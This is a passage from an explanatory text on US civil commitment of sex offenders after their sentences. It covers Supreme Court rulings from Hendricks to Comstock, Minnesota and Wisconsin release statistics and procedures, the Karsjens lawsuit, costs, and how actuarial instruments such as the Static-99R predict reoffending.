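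Breyer found the act's timing even more revealing. A state that wants to treat an offender has every reason to start early, but if it only wants to keep him confined, it can wait until his sentence is about to end, because prison already confines him. Kansas had declared that rehabilitation in prison was unlikely to work, yet its act left offenders there for years before anyone evaluated them for commitment. The state could not easily argue that punishment had to come first, because the treatment it offered was mostly group therapy and a structured ward routine, which prisoners can receive while serving a sentence.

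He also compared Kansas with other states. Of the 17 states with laws for committing or treating dangerous sex offenders, ten began treatment soon after a person was charged. Almost all of the states that waited until the end of a sentence required courts to consider less restrictive options than full confinement, such as supervised release. Only Kansas and Iowa waited without having this requirement, and Iowa's law covered only future convictions.

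The evidence supports Breyer's view of what Kansas was trying to do better than the majority's. The majority relied heavily on the state's assurances about treatment, while Breyer looked at what treatment the state had provided. But Kansas could have met his objection by providing treatment, or by applying the act only to crimes committed after it passed. He also said that a state could confine mentally ill and dangerous people for whom no treatment existed. The justices disagreed about how Kansas had treated Hendricks, but none of them argued that a state may never confine a sex offender after his sentence.

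### When confinement resembles prison

In *Hendricks*, Thomas had counted hospital-like conditions in the state's favor. Washington committed Andre Brigham Young after his last prison term for rape, and he said conditions at the state's commitment center were more restrictive than in prison. The center stood inside a prison's perimeter and relied on the prison for food, medical care and security. Young said staff searched residents' rooms at random, videotaped therapy sessions, and took away privileges from people who refused treatment. A psychologist appointed by a court to look after residents' interests came to suspect that the center was designed to confine people for life.

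Another resident's case supported some of these complaints. In 1994 a federal jury found the center's mental health treatment constitutionally inadequate, and a judge ordered improvements and appointed an official to monitor them. Young argued that a court should release him because these conditions made his commitment a punishment. A federal appeals court said that he deserved a hearing.

The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one in *Seling v. Young*. Washington's highest court had already ruled that the law was civil, and O'Connor held that bad conditions could not make a civil law punitive for a single detainee. She reasoned that if they could, courts could never settle whether a law was valid, because conditions change. She pointed out that detainees could still sue for better care under state law or the Constitution. Due process also required that the conditions and length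 of confinement bear "some reasonable relation" to its purpose.

O'Connor's reasoning avoids endless litigation over whether a law is valid, but the person confined bears most of the risk that the state will break its promises. A state can win approval for its law partly by promising hospital-like conditions and treatment. If it then fails to provide them, a detainee may win an order to improve the center, but he cannot win release by arguing that the failure makes his commitment a second punishment. Washington's center was still under a court order more than six years after the jury's verdict.

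The decision left open whether a court considering a law for the first time may look at actual conditions of confinement when deciding if the law is civil. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that courts should look only at the law itself, and Thomas agreed with him on that point. Stevens, the only dissenter, would have let courts consider conditions at any time.

### How much self-control must a person lack?

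Michael Crane's case was harder than that of Hendricks, who had said that he could not control himself. In 1993 Crane exposed himself to an attendant at a tanning salon and, half an hour later, to a clerk in a video store. He grabbed the clerk by the neck, demanded oral sex and threatened to rape her before running away. He pleaded guilty to aggravated sexual battery, and Kansas then asked a court to commit him.

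Psychologists diagnosed Crane with exhibitionism and antisocial personality disorder. One thought that exhibitionism alone would not qualify him for commitment but that the two disorders together did, because his offenses were becoming more frequent and more aggressive. The state's own experts agreed that he was able to control his dangerous behavior. The jury still found him to be a sexually violent predator, since the judge had not asked it to decide whether he lacked control. The Kansas Supreme Court reversed, reading *Hendricks* to require proof that a person cannot control himself.

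In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state must prove "serious difficulty in controlling behavior" to commit someone. That difficulty, considered with the diagnosis and its severity, must be enough to distinguish the person from a "dangerous but typical recidivist" who belongs in the ordinary criminal system. Breyer, writing for the majority, rejected the state's view that no finding about control was necessary. He also rejected a requirement of total inability to control behavior, because it could prevent states from committing very dangerous people with severe disorders.

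Breyer had a good reason to insist on that distinction. The U.S. Supreme Court cited research suggesting that 40 to 60 percent of male prisoners could be diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder. If that diagnosis and a prediction of danger were enough, a state could commit a large share of its sex offenders as their sentences ended, and *Foucha* would protect very few of them. But Breyer did not say how much difficulty is "serious". He wrote that lack of control cannot be shown with "mathematical precision" and that firm rules do not always work well here.

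Scalia, joined by Thomas, accused the majority of rewriting a decision less than five years old. The jury in *Hendricks* had made no separate finding about self-control, and the Court had still upheld the commitment. He thought a finding that a disorder made someone likely to commit sexual violence already implied that the person had difficulty controlling himself. He also thought self-control was the wrong focus, because a man with "a will of steel" who falsely believes that every woman he meets wants sex from him is dangerous even though he controls his actions.

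Scalia's reading of *Hendricks* is plausible, but it would make the control requirement almost meaningless. If a jury may infer lack of control from the disorder and the predicted danger, the state never has to show how the person differs from other repeat offenders. His example of the deluded man is stronger, because it shows that a disorder can make someone dangerous without impairing his self-control. Breyer partly accepted this, noting that the Court had not usually distinguished between disorders of will, emotion and understanding. He left open whether a state could commit someone whose disorder was purely emotional.

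### Federal prisoners

Congress passed a federal version of these laws in 2006. It lets the government ask a court to commit a person in Bureau of Prisons custody who has engaged in or attempted sexual violence or child molestation. The government must show that the person has a serious mental illness, abnormality or disorder that would cause "serious difficulty in refraining" from such acts if released. The wording closely follows *Crane*, but Congress did not add a separate requirement that a new offense be likely. The crime that put the person in prison does not have to be violent, and three of the first five men to challenge the law were in prison for possessing child pornography.

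The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Comstock* (2010) decided only whether Congress had the power to pass such a law. The Constitution lists Congress's powers, and committing people for mental illness is not among them. But Congress may also pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for using those powers. Justice Breyer reasoned that Congress can create federal crimes, so it can run prisons, and therefore can protect the public from the people held there. He argued that the government could surely refuse to release a prisoner with a dangerous infectious disease.

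Two other points helped the government. Federal law had allowed the commitment of mentally ill and dangerous prisoners after their sentences since 1949, so Breyer regarded the new law as a "modest addition". Congress also had reason to think that states might not take responsibility for these men, partly because years in a distant federal prison can leave someone without legal residence in any state. The law requires the attorney general to try to get a state to take each person and to hand him over if one agrees.

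Thomas, who had upheld the Kansas law, dissented along with Scalia. Thomas argued that the federal law did not carry out any of the powers the Constitution gives Congress, according to SCOTUSblog's *“Broad authority” under Necessary and Proper Clause allows federal civil commitment*. Twenty-nine states had supported the law, but he did not think their support could give Congress a power it lacked.

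In *Comstock*, the justices agreed to hear only the question of Congress's power, so they did not decide whether the federal law satisfies due process. The law requires clear and convincing evidence, while Kansas and Washington require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The trial judge had ruled that the Constitution requires the higher standard.

### Responsible enough to punish, too impaired to release?

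Critics object that these laws treat the same person as both able and unable to control himself. In 1984 Kansas punished Hendricks as a man who could have obeyed the law and chose not to. Ten years later it confined him because he could not control himself. If he lacked control, it is hard to see why he deserved the prison sentence, and if he had it, he should have gone free when the sentence ended, like other offenders who are responsible for their crimes.

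Parts of the *Hendricks* opinions make the objection stronger. Thomas argued that the threat of confinement is unlikely to deter people like Hendricks, but Kansas had relied on that threat when it made his conduct a crime. Breyer compared Hendricks's condition to an "irresistible impulse", which has been a ground for acquittal under some versions of the insanity defense. In *Foucha*, White had assumed that states release sane offenders when their sentences end, even if they are very likely to be dangerous. He thought it strange to do that while holding Foucha, who had not known right from wrong when he committed his crime.

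One possible reply is that a conviction depends on a person's state of mind during the crime, while a commitment depends on his condition now. The Supreme Court recognized in *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966) that a state may commit a mentally ill prisoner when his sentence ends, provided it uses the same procedures as for anyone else. This reply makes sense for a man who develops schizophrenia in prison, but not for Hendricks, because Kansas confined him for a disorder and used the crimes it had already punished him for as evidence of it.

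One could also reply with Thomas's comparison to quarantine, but the two cases differ. A state can punish a thief and then quarantine him for an infectious disease without inconsistency. The disease did not cause the theft, and it can spread whatever the thief decides to do. A sexual assault, by contrast, is something a person does, and if Hendricks had committed another after his release, Kansas would have prosecuted him as a responsible adult.

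The best reply is that self-control is a matter of degree. Criminal law excuses people only for severe incapacity. A man who finds it very hard to resist an urge may still be able to resist it, and a court can fairly blame him when he does not. Many people think that an alcoholic who drives drunk for the fifth time is to blame and is also much more likely than other drivers to do it again. After *Crane*, a state can consistently convict a sex offender and later commit him, because commitment requires proof that he has serious difficulty controlling himself, not that he is completely unable to.

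This reply works only if courts can identify people who have less self-control than ordinary repeat offenders but had enough to deserve punishment. Jurors have little evidence of a man's self-control except his crimes, and he could have a long record whether he struggles to control himself or doesn't try. A diagnosis may not help much. The state's expert gave Young diagnoses that included "paraphilia not otherwise specified (rape)". A paraphilia is an abnormal pattern of sexual interest. It is hard to tell how far such a label explains the rapes rather than just describing them. If jurors infer the disorder from the crimes, and the lack of control from the disorder, they are close to committing a man for his record and dangerousness alone.

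The reply also has consequences for the original sentence. An impairment serious enough to justify confining someone indefinitely should be serious enough for a judge to consider when deciding how much punishment he deserves. It is also a reason to offer him treatment from his first year in prison. Under the original Kansas act, the state did not have to ask whether a prisoner had such an impairment until about two months before his release.

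## Why do so few people leave some of these programs?

Justice Kennedy thought in 1997 that committing sex offenders after their sentences might often mean confining them for life. Minnesota, though, had told its supreme court in 1995 that it expected an average patient to finish treatment in a minimum of 24 months, according to the Sex Offense Litigation and Policy Resource Center's *Sex Offense Civil Commitment* (2024). The center, part of a Minnesota law school, wants the state to repeal its commitment law. Courts did not fully discharge anyone in the first two decades of Minnesota's program.

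A full discharge ends the commitment order, whereas a provisional discharge leaves it in force.

### How many people have left

Courts had not fully discharged anyone from the Minnesota Sex Offender Program when the state's legislative auditor examined it in 2011. By September 2023 they had discharged 21 of the 946 people ever committed. On October 7, 2026, the program's *Client Statistics* (2026) listed 52 full discharges and 160 provisional ones, with 758 people in its facilities. About three-fifths of the full discharges had come since September 2023. The number of people in the facilities still rose slightly over that period, from about 747 to 758, so more people had arrived than left.

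The discharge totals count everyone who has ever received an order. Only 74 people were living in the community in October 2026, and fewer than ten others were waiting for a place there. The other 80 or so people with provisional discharges must have gone on to full discharge, returned to a facility or died.

Advocates give a lower number of full discharges. Janus (2026), in *Since 2012, Minnesota has spent $1.3 billion on an illusion of safety*, put it at 37 in May 2026. Neither Eric Janus, who directs the law school center, nor the program explains the difference. The program counts court-granted discharges, so its total could include people who had not yet left. Janus may also have used an older count. If his figure was current, courts granted 15 full discharges in the next five months, almost as many as in the previous two and a half years. By either count, at most about one in 20 of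 the people ever committed has been fully discharged.

Neighboring Wisconsin has a similar population and has had a commitment law since 1994. *Civil Commitment of Sexually Violent Persons* (Plant, 2021), written for the state's Legislative Fiscal Bureau, reports that Wisconsin courts had fully discharged 228 people by July 2020. The average number of people held fell from 387 in fiscal 2009 to 281 in fiscal 2020.

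More recent official figures for Wisconsin are harder to interpret because the state's secure center at Sand Ridge now also treats men acquitted by reason of insanity and defendants too ill to stand trial, according to the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Sand Ridge Secure Treatment Center*. The center held an average of 252 patients in fiscal 2024, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Wisconsin state corrections populations*, so the number held as sexually violent must be lower. Janus puts that number at 150 and total full discharges at nearly 400. That total would mean just under 30 discharges a year since mid-2020, which is plausible because courts granted between 18 and 31 in each of the three years before.

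Wisconsin also released few people at first. The Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism counted 31 releases in the five years before 2009 and 114 from 2009 through 2013. Officials attributed the increase to treatment and to new data suggesting that committed men were less likely to offend again than experts had thought. In 2009 the state also revised its risk assessment tool, which lowered the scores of some men over 60 and some whose only offenses dated from childhood. The revision made some of these men easier to release even if they themselves had not changed.

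Other states vary just as widely. Together, states had committed more than 4,500 people by 2006, according to the Cicero Institute's *Addressing Psychiatric Capacity Through Trans-Institutionalization of Involuntarily Committed Sex Offenders* (2026). The table combines the law school center's discharge figures with a survey of state programs presented by Minnesota Direct Care and Treatment (2026), the agency that runs Minnesota's program. The survey's figure for Minnesota is slightly below the program's current count, probably because the survey's figure is older.

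| State | People committed, in survey presented June 2026 | Full discharges by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | 725 | 20 |
| New York | 333 | 135 |
| Missouri | 261 | 0 |
| Washington | 90 | 162 |
| North Dakota | 28 | 91 |

Missouri had never fully discharged anyone, while North Dakota had discharged more than three times as many people as it still held. Differences between the people each state committed could hardly explain such a large range.

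### A petition in Minnesota, step by step

A man committed in Minnesota usually goes to one of two secure facilities, at Moose Lake or St. Peter, where he can begin a three-phase treatment program. In Phase I he learns to follow the rules, control his behavior and trust a therapist. In Phase II he talks about his offenses and tries to identify what led to them. In Phase III he gets more freedom and practices what he has learned. The phases have no fixed length, and the law school center reports that people often spend decades in the first two.

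To move closer to release, he usually petitions first for a transfer to Community Preparation Services, a less restrictive facility just outside the razor wire at St. Peter. He gets a court-appointed lawyer and then waits six months to a year for his case to reach the Special Review Board. The board has three members: a lawyer, a psychiatrist or psychologist, and another mental health professional. The program's clinicians send the board a report on his treatment, and state evaluators send an assessment of his risk.

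The board can only make a recommendation. The Commitment Appeal Panel, a court of three judges, hears the case afresh and makes the decision. It may appoint an independent examiner, and in January 2023, 141 petitions were waiting for one. Petitions decided between 2018 and 2021 took an average of 625 days from filing to final order. Program officials told an advisory committee in June 2026 that the process takes about two years, while Janus puts it at about three.

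Some men who won a transfer waited years to be moved. In December 2021 the panel held the state's human services commissioner in contempt for failing to transfer a man, and noted that at least 55 others had faced delays of two years or more. Two men who had each waited more than two years brought *McDeid v. Johnston* (2023), in which the Minnesota Supreme Court held that people have a right to a transfer within a reasonable time and rejected the state's argument that it did not have to obey a transfer order. The legislature approved 30 more beds that year.

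Once he has transferred, the man can petition the same board and panel for provisional discharge. If he succeeds, he may still have to wait for a place to live, as 12 people were doing in July 2026, according to the Minnesota Sex Offender Program (2026). He can later file a third petition, for full discharge. If each petition takes 625 days, he will spend more than five years waiting for rulings, though he can spend the last part outside. If he loses, he must wait six months before petitioning again.

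### Who has to start the process

Most states with these laws review each person's risk every year or two. Minnesota has no automatic review, so a case is reviewed only if someone files a petition. Only about 200 of the more than 700 people held petition each year. Some told the Sex Offense Litigation and Policy Resource Center, which is based at a law school, that they had learned about petitions from other residents. People with dementia or intellectual disabilities may be unable to use the process, even if their condition has made them less dangerous. The program's executive director can petition for anyone at any time, but the center knows of no case where this has happened.

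Wisconsin must examine each person within 12 months of commitment and at least yearly afterward. The state sends the results to the court and gives the person forms for requesting supervised release or full discharge. A man who does not return a form gets no further court review, but the examination does give him recent evidence to use. In fiscal 2020, 17 cases went to trial after an examination or petition. Five ended in discharge, four in supervised release, and eight in continued confinement.

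One Minnesota case shows why regular reviews matter. A court committed a man named Rick in 2004, although actuarial instruments rated his risk as moderate and two court-appointed evaluators thought he could be treated safely in the community. He could not find or pay for the outpatient treatment the court required. Almost 20 years later, citing new research, he argued that the instruments had overstated even that moderate risk. Two experts who had testified for his commitment changed their minds, and a federal trial judge ordered his release. The county appealed. Yearly examinations would have given courts earlier chances to consider that research.

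### What a person must prove

In Wisconsin, a court first checks whether a committed man's discharge petition contains facts that could justify his release. If it does, the state must prove by clear and convincing evidence that he still meets the criteria for commitment. Either side can ask for a six-person jury, and five jurors must agree on the verdict.

Minnesota's written rules look fairly similar. A person seeking provisional or full discharge must first present enough evidence to support his request. His opponents must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that the panel should refuse. But a person seeking only a transfer must prove that the transfer is appropriate.

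The states differ more in what the evidence must show. To be fully discharged in Minnesota, a person must be able to adjust to open society, no longer be dangerous, and no longer need treatment and supervision. A man who is no longer dangerous enough to commit might therefore be denied full discharge because he still seems to need supervision. In 2011 the legislative auditor concluded that Minnesota's standard for release was stricter in practice than those of other states. The auditor recommended allowing provisional discharge for anyone who no longer met the commitment criteria, but the legislature did not make the change.

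A petition for transfer or discharge also has little chance without the program's support. From 2015 to 2021, the program's clinical leaders supported only 15 percent of petitions. The appeal panel granted about 91 percent of those and 9 percent of the rest. For every 100 petitions, this implies that roughly 14 were granted with the program's support and eight without it. This pattern does not prove that the judges simply defer to the clinicians, since both may recognize the same strong cases.

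### Treatment without an end

Minnesota's clinical leaders have based their support mainly on progress in treatment, and most people are stuck in the middle of the program. Between late 2014 and late 2025, the number in Phase II rose from 312 to 544, while the number in Phase III fell from 57 to 20. Some of that fall reflects success, because the people who advance furthest are the most likely to leave. People can also move to Community Preparation Services before finishing Phase II, and 129 of its 139 residents were still in that phase in June 2026.

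Residents describe progress as unpredictable. One, Joshua Brooks, said he had seen 22 therapists in 11 years and that treatment "starts over". Some residents say staff can confine them to their rooms for weeks for breaking rules, and that they miss treatment while confined. Experts appointed by a federal court found that staff had delayed or reversed people's progress over minor infractions or behavior unrelated to the risk of sexual offending.

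A person may also refuse treatment, as about 15 percent of the people in Minnesota's program do. Refusal makes release much less likely, though it doesn't show how dangerous a person is. Someone may refuse because he denies his crimes, has given up hope, or is too ill to take part. Wisconsin courts let a person use evidence other than progress in treatment, such as a new diagnosis, to show that he no longer qualifies for commitment, according to case notes published by the Wisconsin Legislature.

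In Wisconsin, a court can grant supervised release only to someone making significant progress in treatment, but full discharge has no such requirement. Someone who refuses treatment can therefore qualify for full discharge but not for supervised release. Of the 228 people discharged by mid-2020, 137 were discharged directly from the institution, though the state tracks most discharged people by satellite.

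### Why honesty can be risky

Treatment requires people to talk about their offenses. In Minnesota, the clinicians who use these disclosures to judge progress also write the treatment reports that go to the review board. If a man admits to a crime that nobody knew about, he may advance in treatment but also give the state new evidence that he is dangerous. If he says nothing, he may appear to be resisting treatment.

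Therapists need honest accounts because they cannot treat a problem that a patient hides. But a patient cannot speak freely to a therapist whose report may keep him confined. Contesting the commitment may also look bad. The program's presentation to the advisory committee listed "highly litigious" among the traits of people in Phase I. Some residents no doubt file pointless lawsuits, but residents can get out only by going to court.

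### The politics of release

In early 2003, Minnesota's governor, Tim Pawlenty, ordered state agencies to make sure that no committed sex offender was discharged "unless required by law or ordered by a court". His chief of staff said the governor "doesn't want these guys to get out". Judges could still release people, but the agencies that advise judges, and that can file petitions themselves, now knew what the governor wanted.

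Later that year, a man recently released from prison raped and murdered a young woman, Dru Sjodin. The prison system had considered him high-risk but had not sought his commitment. It then reviewed its earlier decisions and referred another 236 people to county attorneys, 18 times as many as the year before. Courts committed about a third of them. Admissions to the program rose from fewer than ten in 2001 to more than 80 in 2007, though the legal standard had not changed. Many of the people who have been inside for 15 or 20 years arrived during this period.

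Officials have strong incentives to oppose release. The public can identify the official who supported releasing a man who then attacks someone, but nobody can prove that a man confined until his death was harmless. The department that ran the program opposed most petitions. It also set the independent examiners' pay, which was low enough to contribute to the shortage of examiners. In each year from 2016 to 2019, legislators declined to fund more places in Community Preparation Services. The program's staff have proposed removing one stage of the petition process, but they told the advisory committee that the idea had made no progress in the legislature, largely because of the subject.

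### Nowhere to live

Even a court order for release does not guarantee that a person will leave. In Wisconsin, the person's home county must find a residence and report to the state within 120 days. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Supervised Release Program* (2025) describes two men from Kenosha County who waited far longer. In February 2020, a court told the county to find a home for one of them, and in March 2022 it did the same for the other. The court did not have a plan for either man until September 2025, when it ordered the state to move both by November 1. Statewide, 14 people with release orders were waiting for homes in September 2025, down from 30 in July 2020.

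Wisconsin's 2018 rule that people must return to their home counties stops one county from sending them all to another. But it also lets a county that cannot or will not find a house delay a release for years.

In California, placements have clustered in the rural parts of San Diego County. In November 2026 a judge was considering whether to place two men, aged 67 and 71, in Boulevard, a desert community of about 750 people. Brennan (2026) reports in *This California county holds half the state’s violent sex offenders* that they would join seven others in the county's backcountry, giving the county more than half of all such placements in the state. If those nine were the county's only placements, California would have no more than 17 people in the community, compared with the 573 people listed as committed in the survey of state programs.

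Joel Anderson, a county supervisor, wants to copy Washington State, which houses some people in group homes with round-the-clock staff. Anderson argues that a more secluded site would be safer for neighbors and give residents more freedom. Such a site could also make judges more willing to approve releases. But a remote group home could become another place of confinement if residents have no way to move on.

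### The *Karsjens* case

In 2011, people confined in Minnesota sued the state in federal court in *Karsjens v. Jesson*. Two years later, a task force set up at a judge's request reported "broad consensus" that Minnesota committed too many people and kept many of them too long. Its members included legislators, prosecutors, judges and advocates for victims. The legislature did not enact the task force's proposals.

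The trial lasted six weeks, and in June 2015 Judge Donovan Frank ruled that the program was unconstitutional. Under *O'Connor* and *Foucha*, a state must release a person when the reason for the commitment no longer exists. Frank found that Minnesota had no reliable way of knowing when that happened. Nobody disputed that some people in the program could live safely in the community or in less restrictive facilities. Frank compared the treatment system to chutes and ladders, because people could slip back after making progress. Later that year he ordered the state to begin evaluating everyone in the program, but the appeals court suspended that order.

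In January 2017 the Eighth Circuit appeals court reversed Frank's ruling because he had applied the wrong legal test. Frank had required Minnesota to show that its law was narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose, because physical freedom is a fundamental right. The appeals court required only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and the law easily met that test because it served to protect the public. Residents challenging how the state ran the program had to show conduct that shocked the conscience. The appeals court did not question Frank's findings of fact, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

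The outcome depended on how closely judges were willing to examine the program. Under the Eighth Circuit's test, a state's system can be constitutional even if it confines people who no longer need to be there, as long as each person can petition for release. But those petitions were slow, which was one of the reasons Frank had ruled for the residents. The second part of the lawsuit, about medical care and living conditions, also failed after several more years in court.

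The case may still have had an effect. Full discharges began only after the 2015 ruling, and the threat of further court orders gave officials a reason to show that people could leave.

### Age, death and unequal commitment

People committed to Minnesota's program are growing old there. Their average age was 54 in October 2026, almost half were over 55, and the oldest was 92. About three-quarters of those held in September 2023 had been there for more than ten years. By that month, at least 94 people had died while committed, more than four times the number fully discharged. Some deaths are expected in an aging group over almost 30 years, so the total alone is not evidence of poor care.

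Black people made up about 15 percent of the program's residents in October 2026, compared with about 7 percent of Minnesota's population in the 2020 census. American Indians made up about 8 percent of residents and about 1 percent of the state's population. These figures do not show whether prosecutors and courts commit people of different races at different rates or whether the disparity already exists among the prisoners they consider.

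Minnesota does not publish figures on sexual orientation. Police and courts used the earlier sexual psychopath laws disproportionately against men they suspected of being gay, sometimes for consensual relationships. The law school center argues that commitment still falls disproportionately on LGBTQ people. One possible reason is that the Static-99R, a widely used actuarial instrument, adds a point for men who have had a male victim, so a gay man may score higher than a straight man with an otherwise identical record.

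Where a person lived also affects the chance of commitment. Counties outside the Twin Cities area account for 62 percent of the program's residents but less than half of the state's population. Each county attorney decides whether to seek commitment, and the auditor found in 2011 that some parts of the state committed people at almost twice the rate of others.

### What confinement costs

Minnesota spent about $175,000 per resident in fiscal 2024. Janus puts the program's total cost in 2026 at $124 million, compared with $79 million for Wisconsin's. Wisconsin's total is lower because its program holds fewer people. Its cost per patient was already about $209,000 in fiscal 2020. Supervised release cost about $79,300 per person.

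These averages overstate how much a state saves by releasing one person, because the state must still pay for the building and most of the staff. Washington has budgeted about $162 million for its program for the two years from mid-2025, according to the Washington Office of Financial Management's *Department of Social and Health Services*. The survey of state programs showed only 90 people committed there, but the money also pays for people awaiting a commitment trial and for housing outside the main center. State budget writers expected to save less than $5 million by closing one unit and shrinking another. Large savings come only when a state releases enough people to close whole buildings.

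### How the programs defend themselves

The main defense of the low release rates is that these programs hold the most difficult cases. Minnesota commits only a small percentage of the sex offenders who leave its prisons. In August 2024, 91 percent of the residents in its program had a diagnosed paraphilic disorder and 90 percent had a personality disorder. Many had refused or failed to complete treatment in prison. We should expect any program that selects people this way to release them slowly.

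However, selection cannot explain why Minnesota releases fewer people than Wisconsin. Minnesota holds more people per capita than any other state, so it has probably committed more people who were borderline cases and should be easier to release. The auditor found in 2011 that some people in the program may have posed less risk than others the state had released when their sentences ended.

Minnesota's program also points out that only a court can commit or discharge anyone, so judges share responsibility for the low numbers. But judges rely on the program's reports and can act only after someone files a petition. The program's director could file one at any time for every resident who seems ready.

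The program has made progress. The number of people in Phase I, its first phase, fell from 234 in 2014 to 84 in 2025. Courts granted 68 provisional discharges between September 2023 and October 2026, compared with 92 in all the years before. But even at this faster rate, granting one to everyone now inside would take more than 30 years, and by then most of them would be over 80 or dead.

Past releases also give states reason to be cautious. By mid-2020, Wisconsin had revoked supervised release for 89 people, almost as many as the 91 it had discharged from supervision. Most of those revocations did not involve a charge for a new sexual offense, but they show that many people struggle to follow the rules outside. A state that releases more people has to be ready to take some of them back.

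Wisconsin and Minnesota have also reached opposite decisions about the same man. Wisconsin evaluated a prisoner named Cook at the end of his sentence for sexual assault and other crimes, and decided he did not qualify for commitment. He moved to Minnesota and spent three years in residential treatment in the community, where his therapists reported good progress and no criminal conduct. A Minnesota court committed him at age 27, although he scored as moderate risk on actuarial instruments and two of three evaluators said he did not meet the state's criteria.

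## How is dangerousness predicted, and how often are the predictions wrong?

Experts predict dangerousness using unaided clinical judgment, an actuarial instrument or structured professional judgment. All three methods do better than guessing, but all three produce many false positives when the base rate is low. Evaluators can also disagree about the same man, as they did about Cook in Minnesota.

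### Three ways to make a forecast

In unaided clinical judgment, an evaluator reads the file, interviews the person and forms an opinion. This was the method of the doctor who would not "feel comfortable in certifying" that Terry Foucha was safe. The evaluator can consider anything, including a threat the person made last week. But two evaluators can weigh the same facts differently, and neither has to explain how they weighed them.

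An actuarial instrument removes most of this discretion. Its developers follow people after release, find which recorded facts are more common among those who reoffend, and assign points to those facts. An evaluator adds up a new person's points and looks up how often earlier people with the same total reoffended.

Structured professional judgment falls between unaided clinical judgment and actuarial tools. The evaluator rates each item on a fixed list of risk factors, then judges whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high without using a formula to combine the ratings. The HCR-20, a common guide for assessing violence risk, lists 20 factors covering a person's history, present mental state and future circumstances. Some of the factors can change, so a treatment team can work on them.

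*Civilly Committed Sex Offenders* (McLawsen, Scalora and Darrow, 2012), a study of men committed in Nebraska, cites a 2009 meta-analysis that compared the methods across many earlier studies of sexual reoffending. Actuarial ratings averaged 0.67 standard deviations higher for men who reoffended than for men who did not. The gap was 0.42 for unaided judgment, and results for structured judgment fell between those two figures. Given one man who reoffended and one who did not, an actuarial instrument would rate the first man higher about 68 percent of the time and unaided judgment about 62 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance.

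Actuarial instruments have a modest advantage over human judgment, but not in every setting. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the judicial officer made better decisions than would have resulted from using the instrument alone.

### What the Static-99R counts

Evaluators in SVP cases often use the Static-99R, which is designed for adult men charged with or convicted of a sexual offense. Its ten items are listed here as *Static-99R Coding Rules* (Phenix, Fernandez and colleagues, 2017) defines them. In these items, the "current" offense is the man's most recent sexual offense.

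| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age at release | 1 if under 35; 0 if 35–39; −1 if 40–59; −3 if 60 or older |
| Never lived with an intimate partner for two years | 1 |
| Conviction for nonsexual violence alongside the current offense | 1 |
| Earlier conviction for nonsexual violence | 1 |
| Earlier sexual offenses | 0 to 3, depending on the number of charges and convictions |
| Four or more earlier sentencing dates | 1 |
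| Conviction for a sexual offense without contact, such as indecent exposure | 1 |
| Any victim who was not a relative | 1 |
| Any victim who was a stranger | 1 |
| Any male victim | 1 |

Total scores range from −3 to 12. The developers chose these items because they correlate with reoffending, whether or not they cause it. A man's stated intention to attack someone again adds nothing to his score, so an evaluator has to report the threat separately.

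Phenix and colleagues tell evaluators to follow the rules "even when strict adherence to the coding rules feels silly". The published reoffending rates apply only to scores produced in the same way, and evaluators who adjust scores to fit their own impressions make them less accurate. Audits of completed forms most often find points added up wrongly. The tally sheet in the manual also contains a misprint, which gives the point for the second item to men who have lived with a partner instead of those who have not. The *Revised Static-99 Coding Form*, a separate score sheet, states this item correctly.

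Age can change a score on the revised Static-99 by four points, more than any other item. The original version, published in 1999, only distinguished men under 25 from everyone else, and its rates substantially overstated the risk of men over 60. The 2009 revision corrected this.

A hypothetical man has never lived with a partner and has one earlier conviction for assault and one for a sexual offense. His latest victim was a stranger, who also counts as a nonrelative. These facts give him five points, and his age then adds or subtracts points. *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives the rates in the next table.

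| Age at release | Score | New sexual charge or conviction within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 6 | 17.6% | 25.0% | 31.2% |
| 37 | 5 | 12.8% | 18.8% | 23.4% |
| 45 | 4 | 9.2% | 13.9% | 17.2% |
| 60 | 2 | 4.6% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

If a man goes straight from a prison term for a sexual offense into civil commitment, evaluators use his current age, because he has not yet been released. His score therefore falls as he ages in confinement, but treatment does not change it. Completing every phase of Minnesota's program would not lower the score of the man in the example, while staying there until he was 60 would lower it by four points. An evaluator can describe his progress in treatment, but only separately from the score.

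### From a score to a percentage

Helmus and colleagues base the five-year rates on 12 groups of men, mostly released from prison or under supervision in North America and Europe. Of these 7,244 men, 483 (just under 7 percent) faced a new sexual charge or conviction within five years. Few men had very high scores, so the researchers fitted a curve to all the data instead of calculating the rate for each score separately. On that curve, each extra point multiplies the odds of reoffending by about 1.45. Four extra points multiply the odds by more than four, raising the rate from 4.6 percent at a score of 2 to 17.6 percent at a score of 6.

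The 20-year figures are projections that extend the shorter follow-ups using earlier research on how quickly the yearly risk falls when men stay free of new sexual offenses.

The workbook has a second table for men whom officials had already singled out as high-risk or in need of intensive treatment. A man who scores 6 has a five-year rate of 25.7 percent in that table, compared with 17.6 percent in the first, and a 20-year rate of 44.5 percent, compared with 31.2 percent. The evaluator has to decide which group the man resembles more. The second table is based on much less evidence, since its ten-year rates come from only 350 men.

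Both tables leave out unreported or uncharged offenses, so they understate how many men reoffend. But they count offenses such as indecent exposure, which may not meet an SVP law's definition of sexual violence. For a court deciding whether to commit someone, these errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows their net effect.

### Ranking people and getting the rates right

Discrimination is an instrument's ability to give higher scores to people who go on to reoffend than to people who do not. Researchers usually measure it with the AUC (area under the curve). An AUC of 0.70 means that a randomly chosen reoffender has a 70 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

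An instrument is well calibrated if the rates it predicts match what happens. If it assigns a group a 30 percent rate of reoffending and only 15 percent reoffend, it is badly calibrated, even if it ranked everyone in the right order. Discrimination, the ability to rank people by risk, is enough to decide who should get the most supervision, but a court that has to decide whether someone is "likely" to reoffend needs calibration as well.

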